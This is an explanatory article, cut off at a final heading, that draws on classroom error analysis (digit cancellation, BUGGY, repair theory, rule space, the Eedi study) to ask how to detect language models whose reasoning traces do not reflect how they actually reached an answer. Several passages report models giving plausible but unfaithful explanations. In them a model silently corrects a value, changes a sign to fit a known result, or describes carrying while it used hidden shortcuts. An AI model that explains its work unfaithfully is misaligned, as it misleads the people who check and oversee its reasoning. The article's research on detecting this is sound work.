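# Using mathematics error analysis to detect unfaithful reasoning in language models

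## What it means to reach a right answer by invalid steps

Mathematics teachers have long used error analysis, which means reading a pupil's working to find the rule or belief that produced the answer. They need it because a wrong rule can give a right answer. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The answer is correct, but the step is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors. Language models usually write out steps before they answer, and sometimes the answer is right but the steps do not support it. The question is whether error analysis can detect these cases, and what anyone can then conclude about how the model got its answer.

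Cancelling a digit shared by the numerator and denominator almost never gives the right value. Write the numerator as 10a + c and the denominator as 10c + b, where c is the shared digit. The pupil's rule of cancelling c gives a/b, which equals the true value only when c(10a − b) = 9ab. For 16/64, both sides equal 36. *Anomalous Cancellation*, Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions of this form without a zero, so the rule works for one in ninety of them. For 16/65, it gives 1/5, but the true value is closer to 1/4.

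People who know better can still accept an invalid step when it gives the right answer. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story about the lecturer Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 64/16 to 4 in front of a class by cancelling the 6s. In the story, a minute passed before one student objected.

A marker who looks only at the answer gives full marks to a pupil who reached it by invalid steps. Real mark schemes can be only slightly more careful. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that pupils in England sit at about sixteen, generally gives full marks for a correct response unless the question asks for working. Examiners who suspect a wrong method must give the pupil the benefit of the doubt and penalise only when there is none. One question on that paper asks pupils to put 0.7, 3/4 and 80%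 in order. The right order earns both marks without working, but a pupil who shows working earns both only if none of it is incorrect, so a pupil with a bad method can score higher by not showing it. SQA, the Scottish examining body, instead gives no marks for a correct answer without working unless the marking instructions make an exception.

Most published scores for language models count final answers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object that such scores reveal little about how a model produced an individual solution. They want researchers to assess the steps as well, for two separate properties, validity and faithfulness.

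### Valid steps and faithful traces

A reasoning trace is the set of steps a language model writes before or alongside its answer. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that researchers define "step" differently. Some split a trace at every sentence, others split it at every blank line, and others have a second model split it. An invalid step is one that does not follow from what precedes it and from accepted facts, which is a different fault from a gap in explanation. If a trace contains "next, we add 42 to 16" without explaining the 42, Lee and Hockenmaier call the step incoherent, but it may still be valid, because a reader could perhaps work out where the 42 came from.

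A flawed correct solution has the right final answer but at least one invalid step. Many papers call this a "false positive", which can be confusing because the term also applies when a grader wrongly flags good work.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A reasoning trace is therefore unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, whether or not its steps are valid. Validity and faithfulness vary independently, as shown by four invented pupils who all simplify 16/64 to 1/4.

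| | Trace faithful | Trace unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Steps valid** | Divides top and bottom by 16, and writes that down. | Copies 1/4 from a neighbour, then writes out a correct division by 16. |
| **Steps invalid** | Believes in cancelling digits, strikes out the 6s, and gets 1/4 that way. | Copies 1/4 from a neighbour, then strikes out the 6s to have some working to show. |

A teacher who marks the working can tell which row of this table a pupil belongs in, but identifying the column is much harder because the two pupils in each row hand in identical pages.

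Teachers often see pupils apply a wrong rule in good faith. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. The pupil's account honestly describes the rule they used, so a teacher who reads it learns exactly what to correct.

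Like the pupil who copies an answer and then derives it, a model can reach an answer one way and explain it with different steps that no marker could fault. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The first is a hypothetical medical model that takes a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification and may well find it useful, but would be wrong to think that it produced the diagnosis. The second is from a study of addition, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits and left out the lookup-like shortcuts that researchers had found inside it.

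Researchers often blur the distinction between validity and faithfulness, partly because they use "faithfulness" for both. Lee and Hockenmaier find that the word's most common meaning in this literature is logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. The first, based on consistency, compares the model's step and answer with the true ones and counts any mismatch as unfaithful. A wrong step with a right answer is therefore unfaithful, and so is the work of the pupil who honestly follows a wrong rule. The paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation the model made up afterwards. The second definition is causal and requires the answer to depend on the written step, but it also requires the step to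 be correct.

Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a faithful trace requires sound reasoning. They first write that it is not strictly required, "because the model can itself reason incorrectly", but a paragraph later they list soundness among the jointly necessary conditions. Only the earlier statement fits the table.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness in principle. Two annotators labelled traces from four models on questions in logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. They judged 185 of 790 right answers to have unfaithful traces, and 189 of 393 wrong answers to have faithful ones. The second figure suggests that a mistaken trace can still be faithful. Both figures need some caution because the annotators could not see inside the models and relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided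 explanations. If a model copied an answer and gave a flawless derivation for it, the trace would show no such signs, and the annotators would have judged it faithful.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, acknowledges the general limit that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

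### From an invalid step to another source

Even if validity and faithfulness are independent, checking the written steps for errors can help detect unfaithful reasoning. If the answer depended on those steps, an invalid one should usually make the answer wrong. When the answer is right anyway, something other than the written steps probably supplied it, such as a memory of the problem from training or a calculation that the model never wrote down.

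When a right answer follows an invalid step, the strength of the evidence that the answer came from somewhere else depends on how often that step, followed honestly, would give the right answer to that problem. Suppose a hundred pupils all hand in work with digits struck out. Ninety believe in the rule, and the other ten copied the answer from the back of the book and struck out digits for show. If each pupil gets a fraction drawn at random from the 360, the ninety believers will produce one right answer on average and the ten copiers will produce ten, so about ten of every eleven right answers will have been copied. If everyone instead gets 16/64, where striking out the 6s gives the correct answer of 1/4, all hundred will be right, and a right answer won't help identify the copiers.

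There are three ways a right answer can come at least largely from a trace that contains an invalid step.

An invalid step can produce the right answer by coincidence, as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 does. Yuan and colleagues (2025) use this fraction in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate "numerical coincidence", one of the categories into which they sorted the flaws in a small model's correct solutions. Two errors can also cancel, as when a pupil drops a minus sign in one line and another three lines later. The written steps may still be an honest record of the pupil's reasoning. The grading instructions in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) class such a pair of errors as unfaithful, along with a sign that the model changes without justification to match a known result. The unjustified sign change is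 much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because it suggests that the model had the result before it finished the derivation. Cancelling errors might have the same explanation, or they might be accidental.

A solution can also reach the right answer because its error doesn't affect the result. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = −5 where the correct value is 5, in a problem that asks only for |x|. The answer still comes from the working, but it doesn't depend on the sign that was wrong. Some lapses of rigour are harmless for the same reason. A solver who divides by x without checking that x is not zero has left a gap in the argument, but the gap doesn't affect the answer if x turns out to be 2.

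The last exception, silent correction, is only a partial one. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. With those sides at 5 and 12, the written steps give a perimeter of 33, but the model gets 30. Some unwritten computation supplied the 13, so the trace is unfaithful at that point, and Barez and colleagues classify it that way. But the model may still have used the rest of the derivation, so the correction doesn't show that it had already computed the perimeter before writing the steps.

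These exceptions made up 37 of the 131 flaws that Yuan and colleagues sorted, with 22 coincidences and 15 errors that had no effect on the answer. Some coincidences are to be expected in a sample of right answers, because it leaves out the cases where a wrong rule gave a wrong answer and keeps those where it happened to give the right one. An invalid step under a right answer is therefore a reason to test the trace further, for instance by changing the numbers. A trace with no invalid steps can still be unfaithful, since the pupil who copied and then divided by 16 would pass every check on the working.

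### Three techniques from the classroom

Teachers and education researchers have three tools that could be used to examine a model's trace. A catalogue of misconceptions lists pupils' stable wrong beliefs about a mathematical idea and the errors to expect from each. A buggy procedure, or malrule, is a correct procedure altered by a small, systematic fault, which a researcher specifies precisely enough to run as a program and compare its output with the pupil's work. A rubric lists the criteria and points for marking a solution, and it lets a marker give credit for the steps as well as the answer, which is known as process grading.

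### How to score a grader

Each of these tools ends in a judgement that someone has to check, and increasingly a language model makes that judgement instead of a person. Researchers usually check the model by comparing its marks with an expert's marks on the same work. In the invented example below, a model and an expert have both marked the same 100 solutions, all with right answers.

| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
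| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine: flawed** | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| **Machine: sound** | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If we take the expert's judgments as correct, the 12 sound solutions that the grader flagged are false alarms, and the 4 flawed ones that it passed are misses. Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, here 16 out of 28, or 57%.

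The two graders agree on 84 solutions out of 100, which sounds better than it is. A machine that passed everything would agree with this expert 80 times and find no flaws at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned the same number of flags at random. Both would flag a solution with probability 0.28 × 0.20 and both would pass it with probability 0.72 × 0.80, so p_e = 0.632. Kappa is then 0.208/0.368, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the machine that passes everything.

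When graders award marks on a scale, say from 0 to 7, researchers often use the quadratic weighted form. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

Precision and kappa both depend on how common flawed work is. Suppose the same machine, which catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones, grades 1,000 solutions of which only 20 are flawed. It still finds 16 of them but also raises 147 false alarms, so precision drops to about 10% and kappa to about 0.14. Two studies that report different kappas may therefore have used equally good graders on sets of work with different proportions of flawed solutions.

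It also matters when the graders' marks were compared. Shen and colleagues report kappas between 0.81 and 0.97 for their two annotators, which is very high for a property nobody can observe. But those figures come from after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. They show that two people could reach a consensus, but not how often they would have agreed without discussion.

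## How buggy-procedure models diagnose students

A buggy procedure predicts an exact answer to every problem, so a teacher who suspects one can check for it from the pupil's answers alone. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this idea into a computer program called BUGGY. They had found that pupils usually follow procedures well but often follow the wrong ones. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote the carried 1 in place of the units digit, so 923 + 481 came to 114. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random.

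He did the same in multiplication. For 68 × 46, he multiplied 8 by 6 to get 48 and wrote down the 4, then multiplied 6 by 4 to get 24 and wrote down the 2, so his answer was 24. A word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828. He set out the sum correctly on scratch paper and got 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

### Running the faulty versions

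BUGGY represents a skill as a "procedural network", in which large procedures call smaller ones. Subtraction calls one procedure to set out the problem and another to work through the columns. The column procedure looks up a subtraction fact, but if the lower digit is larger, it first calls a borrowing procedure, which takes one from the next digit to the left and adds ten to the current digit. Several procedures can share a smaller one, so a single fault in carrying could spoil both the boy's addition and his multiplication.

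For each small procedure, Brown and colleagues stored the correct version and an average of two or three faulty ones. The computer can swap in a faulty version and run the whole network, which then gives the answers that a pupil with that bug would give. To diagnose a real pupil, the computer runs each faulty version on the problems the pupil did and keeps the versions that reproduce the pupil's answers, both right and wrong. If no single bug fits, it tries combinations.

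This method can only find faults in steps that the network includes. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. If the network leaves out the step of copying down the problem, no swap will reproduce that pupil's errors.

The choice of problems matters as much as the list of bugs. The table gives the answers that four procedures produce on three subtractions.

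| Procedure | 52 − 28 | 50 − 23 | 58 − 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 24 | 27 | 35 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| Borrow, but do not reduce the tens | 34 | 37 | 35 |
| Under a zero, copy the lower digit | 24 | 33 | 35 |

All four procedures give 35 for 58 − 23, so that problem can't show which one a pupil used. The first three give different answers to 52 − 28, but the fourth gives the correct answer. A pupil using the fourth gets 50 − 23 wrong, but the answer, 33, is the same as that of a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Telling all four apart therefore requires both 52 − 28 and 50 − 23.

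A pupil with one of these bugs can do quite well on an ordinary worksheet. Of the 4,095 ways to subtract one two-digit number from another that is at least as large, 2,475 need no borrowing. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger therefore gets 60% of these problems right, whereas cancelling a shared digit works for one fraction in ninety. So a right answer to a randomly chosen subtraction problem is weak evidence that the pupil can subtract.

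BUGGY was originally the name of a game for training teachers, in which the computer plays a pupil with a bug and the players set it problems. In a session that Brown and colleagues reproduce, the computer first answered 17 + 5 = 13. The team of players tried two similar problems and announced that they had found the bug. They thought the pupil was adding the carried 1 back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. The computer was actually adding up all the digits, 1 + 7 + 5. Both rules give 13 for the first problem and 15 for 18 + 6, which the team tried next. They differ on 21 + 39, where the team's rule gives 51 and the computer's gives 15, and the game used that problem to reject the diagnosis. The team had tested their idea only on problems that resembled the first one, which Brown and colleagues call a poor diagnostic strategy.

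In their 1978 paper on BUGGY, Brown and Burton reported a much larger trial of the diagnostic program, using about 20,000 test items from some 1,300 pupils.

### The pupils DEBUGGY could not diagnose

Burton's next program, DEBUGGY, was better at finding combinations of bugs. A library of a hundred bugs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so trying them all is slow. DEBUGGY instead used the kinds of error a pupil made to pick out likely bugs, then gathered evidence for each (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, 1989). In the same paper's list of the most common subtraction bugs, taking the smaller digit from the larger comes first with 124 cases, and borrowing without reducing the next digit has 22.

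Many pupils' answers matched no combination of bugs in the library. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, reports DEBUGGY's diagnoses of 1,013 pupils' subtraction tests. A "slip" here is a careless error that the pupil does not make consistently, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5.

| DEBUGGY's verdict | Pupils | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 98 | 10% |
| Slips only | 198 | 20% |
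| One or more bugs | 340 | 34% |
| No diagnosis | 377 | 37% |

The program failed on more than a third of all pupils, and on 53% of the 717 who made errors other than slips.

VanLehn's main explanation is that the undiagnosed pupils made too many slips, which obscured any underlying pattern. Some also switched bugs during the test. Others seem to have struggled through the first part, given up, and used an easy wrong method for the rest. Several had apparently looked at a neighbour's paper, and no model of subtraction would explain their answers.

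Human analysts could explain more test papers than DEBUGGY when they had more information. VanLehn gave 67 pupils two tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between, and matched each problem on the first test with a very similar one on the second. By comparing the pairs, the analysts could separate slips from bugs, and they left 11 of the 134 papers unexplained, compared with 44 for DEBUGGY. The analysts' figure may be too favourable, though. VanLehn admits to hoping for bugs that would confirm his theory, so he used DEBUGGY's diagnoses in the rest of his work.

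### Patches at the point where a pupil gets stuck

As Brown and VanLehn note in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, the catalogue described a pupil's errors as a combination of bugs specified in advance, but it did not explain where the bugs came from. Their explanation, known as repair theory, is that many bugs are improvisations by pupils who know only part of a procedure. When pupils reach a step they cannot carry out, they improvise a way to continue rather than stopping as a computer program would. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) calls the point where the pupil gets stuck an impasse and the improvisation a repair.

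The theory also has to explain why some errors never occur. Brown and VanLehn added "critics", checks that reject a patch if the resulting work looks unreasonable. They wanted to rule out procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no pupil would use them. They acknowledged that the theory was unfinished, since the part that generates incomplete procedures had known faults.

For example, *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) traces the bug of always borrowing from the leftmost column to textbooks that introduce borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In these problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so the examples don't show which description matters. According to VanLehn, a cautious pupil remembers both, then gets stuck on 365 − 109 because no column fits both descriptions.

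The pupil can get past this point in at least three ways. If they drop the requirement that the column be next to the current one, they borrow from the 3 and get 166. If they skip taking the one away, they get 266. If they drop the requirement that the column be leftmost, they borrow from the 6 and get 256, which is correct.

A pupil who gets 256 in this way writes the same valid steps as a pupil who knows where to borrow. The difference would show only on other problems. VanLehn reproduces a test on which one pupil used all three patches. The pupil skipped the reduction on three problems, borrowed from the correct column on the next two where the same difficulty arose, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. A teacher who marked only the middle two would have seen nothing wrong with the borrowing.

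VanLehn calls such switching "bug migration". Repair theory predicted it before anyone had found it in the data, which he counts as an early success for the theory. Instability was common in his two-day experiment, where only 3 of the 67 pupils had the same bugs on both days. Another 12 got stuck at the same points both times but patched them differently, as the theory expects. Another 13 got stuck at a point on one day but not the other, which the theory does not explain. Most of the remaining pupils knew the correct procedure and made only slips.

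Letting pupils change patches makes the theory harder to test. VanLehn's program Sierra simulated a pupil learning from textbook lessons and then improvising on a test. The test had seven columns that required borrowing from a zero. VanLehn estimated that a simulated pupil who could choose a new patch each time could complete the test in about 20⁷ ways, or more than a billion, although many of the results would probably be identical. He therefore switched migration off and tested only whether Sierra predicted the right stable bugs.

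Sierra found bugs that people had missed. By the end of the main study, DEBUGGY's library held 103 bugs, and three analysts who had searched the pupils' papers thought few if any remained. VanLehn had to add 44 more to describe the answers Sierra predicted. When he reran DEBUGGY on the pupils' papers, it found six of the added bugs, two of them seven times each. The 375 papers that DEBUGGY could now diagnose contained 134 different bugs or combinations of bugs, 99 of which occurred only once, so a catalogue of common errors would have missed most of the variety.

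### How wrong rules raise test scores

Most tests record only how many answers are right. Snow and Lohman describe the usual score as a "convenient summary of amount correct regardless of how obtained" (cited in Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000). Kikumi Tatsuoka and Menucha Birenbaum studied how much wrong methods could raise that score.

In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) studied signed numbers, where many wrong rules can give right answers. They gave a 64-question test to 127 eighth graders who had just finished three weeks of lessons on the topic. One pupil ignored the signs, added the two numbers, and gave the answer the sign of the larger. This rule gives 15 instead of 9 for 12 + −3, but it gives the right answer whenever both numbers have the same sign, as in −14 + −5 = −19. For some pupils,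 as many as 27 of the 64 marks would have to change from right to wrong if wrong rules were to earn no credit.

Their method splits each answer into a size and a sign and lists the possible ways of getting each, without needing a procedural network. For addition, it combines three ways of getting the size with six ways of choosing the sign, which gives 18 possible rules. Suppose a pupil answers −5 + 6 with +11. The pupil must have added the sizes, but may have chosen the plus sign because the larger number has it, because the second number has it, or because they always write plus. The same pupil then answers 7 + −9 with +16. The larger number is now negative, and it is also the second number, so only "always write plus" fits both answers. Under that rule the pupil should answer −3 + −4 with +7, and they do.

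Tatsuoka and colleagues doubted that one network could work for all pupils, as BUGGY assumed for whole numbers. They found that children who had learned signed numbers from a number line made different errors from those who had learned them through verbal rules and stories. A library of bugs built in one classroom may therefore fit another badly. They also gave pupils a computerised test that diagnosed their rules, followed by a short review lesson and another test. Quite a few pupils switched rules between tests, sometimes from the right rule to a wrong one.

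Tatsuoka later developed rule space, a statistical method that allows for pupils who do not follow a rule perfectly. It plots each pupil by estimated general ability and by how unusual the pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers is for that ability. It also plots each known wrong rule at the point where a pupil who followed it perfectly would fall. Pupils who follow the rule with occasional slips should fall near that point, and the method assigns each pupil to the most probable rule.

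Rule space still needs questions on which different rules give different answers. Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, discusses an error that 2.8% of pupils made when subtracting mixed numbers. When they needed to borrow, they took one from the whole number and added 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator was. This works when the denominator is 10. For 3 2/10 − 1 5/10, the pupil rewrites the first number as 2 12/10 and gets the correct answer, 1 7/10. For 3 2/7 − 1 5/7, the same rule gives 1 7/7, or 2, but the correct answer is 1 4/7. A test whose borrowing questions all use tenths cannot detect the error, so Tatsuoka requires at least one with another denominator.

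Many later diagnostic tests use the DINA model, which Junker and Sijtsma set out under that name in 2001. The letters stand for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The model asks which skills a pupil has, and does not represent wrong rules at all. Let q_jk be 1 if question j needs skill k and 0 if it doesn't, and let α_ik be 1 if pupil i has that skill and 0 if not. The model multiplies over all the skills:

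η_ij = ∏ₖ α_ik^(q_jk)

With 0⁰ taken as 1, skills that the question does not need have no effect, and η_ij is 1 only if the pupil has every skill that it does need. The probability of a right answer is then

P(X_ij = 1) = (1 − s_j)^(η_ij) × g_j^(1 − η_ij)

The slip parameter s_j is the chance that a pupil with all the needed skills gets question j wrong. The guess parameter g_j is the chance that a pupil who lacks at least one of those skills gets it right.

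The second parameter, g_j, treats every right answer without mastery as noise. That suits a pupil who picks at random from four options, but the pupil who adds 10 to the numerator gets every question in tenths right because of that rule. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that this pupil can borrow, and use illustrative values of 0.1 for slips and 0.2 for guesses. After three right answers in tenths, the probability rises to 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.2³), or 99%. It rises this high because the model assumes that the answers are independent given the pupil's skills, whereas a wrong rule makes them depend on one another. Fitting g_j to real data would not help much if only a few pupils had the bug, since the parameter averages over everyone who lacks the skill.

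### Asking pupils how they got the answer

In the doctoral dissertation *Error Patterns*, Orey found that most computer systems for diagnosing arithmetic analyzed only answers, and that teachers learned little from the resulting error patterns about how to help. Other researchers met with pupils in person instead.

In 1977 the Australian teacher Anne Newman published a procedure for interviewing pupils about questions they had got wrong. The interviewer asks the pupil to read the question aloud, say what it means, say how to find the answer, work it out while explaining each step, and write the answer down. Newman classified an error by the first stage at which the pupil failed: reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills or encoding. BUGGY dealt only with process skills. The interview would have shown that the boy who wrote 3191 could read the word problem, understand it and choose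 the right sum, and that he first went wrong when he added.

In 1979, Hendrik Radatz classified errors by cause. He attributed them to difficulties with language, difficulties with spatial information such as diagrams, gaps in required facts and skills, rigid habits carried over from earlier tasks, and the use of irrelevant rules. Radatz acknowledged that these causes are hard to separate because the same error can come from different ways of thinking. A marker who identifies exactly what is wrong with a step may therefore still not know what caused the error.

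Both schemes classify errors, so they can miss pupils who get right answers by wrong rules. Stanley Erlwanger described such a pupil in 1973 after interviewing Benny, a twelve-year-old at an American school where children worked through mathematics booklets at their own pace and moved on after scoring about 80% on a test. Benny's teacher thought he was one of the best pupils in the class. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the numerator and denominator and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. To add decimals, he added the digits and gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so 0.3 + 0.4 became 0.07. Counting decimal places this way is correct for multiplication, and Benny rightly gave 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5.

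Benny also revised his rules. He knew that the answer key accepted only one form of each answer, and had come to think of mathematics as a search for that form. When his answer didn't match the key, he looked for another rule that would produce one that did. His test scores therefore partly reflected how well he had adapted to the key.

Computer diagnosis worked best on pupils who kept to one rule and answered enough questions to reveal it. Tatsuoka and colleagues state that four well-chosen questions can identify any of their addition rules if the pupil is consistent, but that a pupil who changes rules from problem to problem is very hard to diagnose by any method. VanLehn thought the usual twenty-question test was too short to trace such changes with confidence. Modern libraries of wrong rules, written as code to run against language models, also need a consistent method and enough answers.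 Researchers can easily get hundreds of answers from a model, but a single reasoning trace supplies only one, and the model may use a different method on the next problem.

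## Right answers with wrong reasoning in pupils' work

When several rules lead to the same answer, the answer alone can't show which one a pupil used, but a sentence of explanation sometimes can. Eedi, an online mathematics platform, has collected pupils' multiple-choice answers and short written explanations. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) used 20,964 of these responses to study whether language models can spot flawed reasoning behind a right answer. The responses cover 15 questions, and the explanations average 16 words.

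In about 60% of the responses, the pupil chose the right answer and gave sound reasoning. In another 38%, the pupil chose a wrong answer that reflected a misconception. Only 343 responses, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. A grader that ignored the explanations, passing every right answer and flagging every wrong one, would be correct 98.4% of the time but would miss all 343.

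### Questions that let a wrong rule through

Two of the 15 questions produced 71% of the flawed right answers. In both, a wrong rule happens to give the right number, as in the earlier example of (−8) − (−5), where the pupil takes 5 from 8 and puts a minus sign in front. For any problem (−a) − (−b), with a and b positive, the true answer is b − a, while the rule gives the difference between a and b with a minus sign in front. The two agree whenever a is larger than b, so a teacher who always makes a the larger number, as in ordinary subtraction, will never see the rule fail.

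In *On Formative Assessment in Math*, Barton (2018) gives five rules for writing questions and finds this one the hardest to follow: "It cannot be answered correctly while still holding a key misconception." Barton teaches in the UK and has written about 3,000 multiple-choice questions. One of his examples breaks the rule, though it looks sound at first. It asks pupils to pick the multiple of 6 from 20, 62, 24 and 26. Many pupils confuse multiples with factors, but none of the options is a factor of 6, so a pupil with that confusion can still choose 24. He prefers to ask which of 7, 13.5, 54 and 3 is a factor of 27, because a pupil who mixes up the two words will choose 54.

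Barton wants to learn what pupils understand from their answers alone, but in class he still asks for their reasons and then has everyone vote again. Some pupils may copy whoever they think is cleverest, so he follows up with another question on the same skill. His rule can exclude only the misconceptions that the question writer has thought of. The Eedi explanations show which misconceptions go undetected when a question breaks the rule.

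### How many cases the graders caught

Imran and Bulathwela tested three graders on a held-out set of 3,702 responses, which included 61 right answers with flawed reasoning and 2,221 with sound reasoning. They trained one grader, a small, older language model called BERT, on labelled responses. They prompted the other two, both Google models, without training them: Gemini 3 Flash, which is proprietary, and Gemma 4 26B, which anyone can download and run on consumer hardware. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

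| Grader | Flawed right answers caught | 95% interval | Sound right answers wrongly flagged | False alarms per catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 35 of 61 (57.4%) | 44.5–69.4% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 of 61 (70.5%) | 57.7–80.9% | 8.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 of 61 (83.6%) | 72.1–91.4% | 18.0% | 7.8 |

With only 61 cases, the intervals are wide, and Gemini's interval overlaps the other two. The real uncertainty is probably larger. If the test set resembles the full data, about 43 of the 61 cases come from the same two questions, so the results may not carry over to other questions.

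Imran and Bulathwela also tried five standard ways of improving a classifier like BERT, such as giving rare cases more weight in training. None moved recall outside BERT's original interval. This rules out a large improvement, but there could still be a useful one, since catching seven more of the 61 would keep recall within the interval.

BERT seems to have missed right answers with wrong reasoning because it relied on whether the answer was right. The researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. The answer contributed most in the cases BERT missed, while the explanation contributed most in the cases it caught. Training would encourage BERT to rely on the answer, because the answer alone gives the correct label for more than 98% of responses. The integrated gradients result applies to BERT as a trained classifier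 and doesn't establish why Gemini or Gemma missed the cases they did.

The prompted models could label a right answer "clear reasoning", "misconception detected" or "needs clarification". BERT lacked the third option, which was meant for explanations too brief to judge. Gemma used it for another 7 of the 61 cases and labelled only 3 as clear reasoning. But it gave that label to only 62.4% of the right answers with sound reasoning, so more than a third of the pupils who had reasoned well would have faced a question about their work.

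Some of those 7 cases may not be misconceptions. Human annotators marked most of them "Irrelevant", which meant that they couldn't identify a specific misconception either. A pupil who knows the method but types something unhelpful in the explanation box could end up in this group. Low recall may therefore be partly due to labels that no grader could infer from the text.

The instructions made a large difference to the results. The researchers gave the prompted models a mark scheme describing the expected method. When they removed it, Gemma caught just as many flawed answers but wrongly flagged 25.4% of the sound ones, up from 18.0%. The mark scheme apparently helped it recognise sound reasoning rather than flawed reasoning. Small changes to the prompt's wording changed balanced accuracy, which averages performance across the categories, by only one percentage point, but replacing the separate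 criteria with a holistic judgement lowered it by 27 points.

### False alarms and the choice of base

Flawed right answers are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches. In an earlier study of the Eedi responses, the same two researchers found that the best model caught 84% of the flawed right answers, and they reported 4.3 false alarms for every catch. That ratio depends on which responses count as possible false alarms.

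Out of 1,000 responses, about 16 are right answers with flawed reasoning, and this model would catch 13 or 14 of them. At 4.3 false alarms per catch, it would also raise about 59 false alarms, which is 6% of the other 984 responses. But about 380 of those 984 are wrong answers, which can be identified with an answer key. If the grader checks only the reasoning behind right answers, false alarms can come only from the 600 or so with sound reasoning. A 6% rate would then produce about 36 false alarms, or 2.7 per catch.

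The newer paper reports roughly 8 false alarms per catch for Gemma, counting only false alarms on right answers with sound reasoning. On that base, the ratio nearly tripled, from 2.7 to 7.8. The published figures show a smaller rise, from 4.3 to 7.8, because the earlier figure uses a different base.

Imran and Bulathwela's results do not support their conclusion that using such a grader on its own is "not viable at any foreseeable accuracy". BERT flagged about 51 right answers in the test set as having wrong reasoning, and 35 of those flags were correct, a precision of 69%. It missed 26 other cases. A grader with Gemma's recall would reach a precision of 50% if it wrongly flagged no more than 2.3% of the right answers with sound reasoning. Gemma wrongly flagged 18% of them, but BERT's rate was already below 2.3%. However, BERT was trained on labelled responses, probably to the same questions,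 and a teacher with a new question would not have these.

Knowing which questions lead pupils to use wrong rules would also help. Suppose each of the 15 questions had the same number of responses, the same share of sound right answers, and the same error rates from Gemma. About 9% of responses to the two troublesome questions would be flawed right answers, compared with 0.5% for the other thirteen. Gemma would raise about 1.5 false alarms for each flawed right answer it caught on those two questions and about 24 on the rest, compared with 8 overall.

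The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. A teacher who has to review every flag will lose time to false alarms and may stop trusting the system. If an automated tutor instead asks the pupil to explain a step, a false alarm does little harm, because explaining is good practice anyway. Imran and Bulathwela propose that the tutor also set a similar problem on which the suspected misconception would give a wrong answer. They generated follow-up questions for seven right answers with flawed reasoning, but no pupils have tried them yet.

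### Detecting an error and naming it

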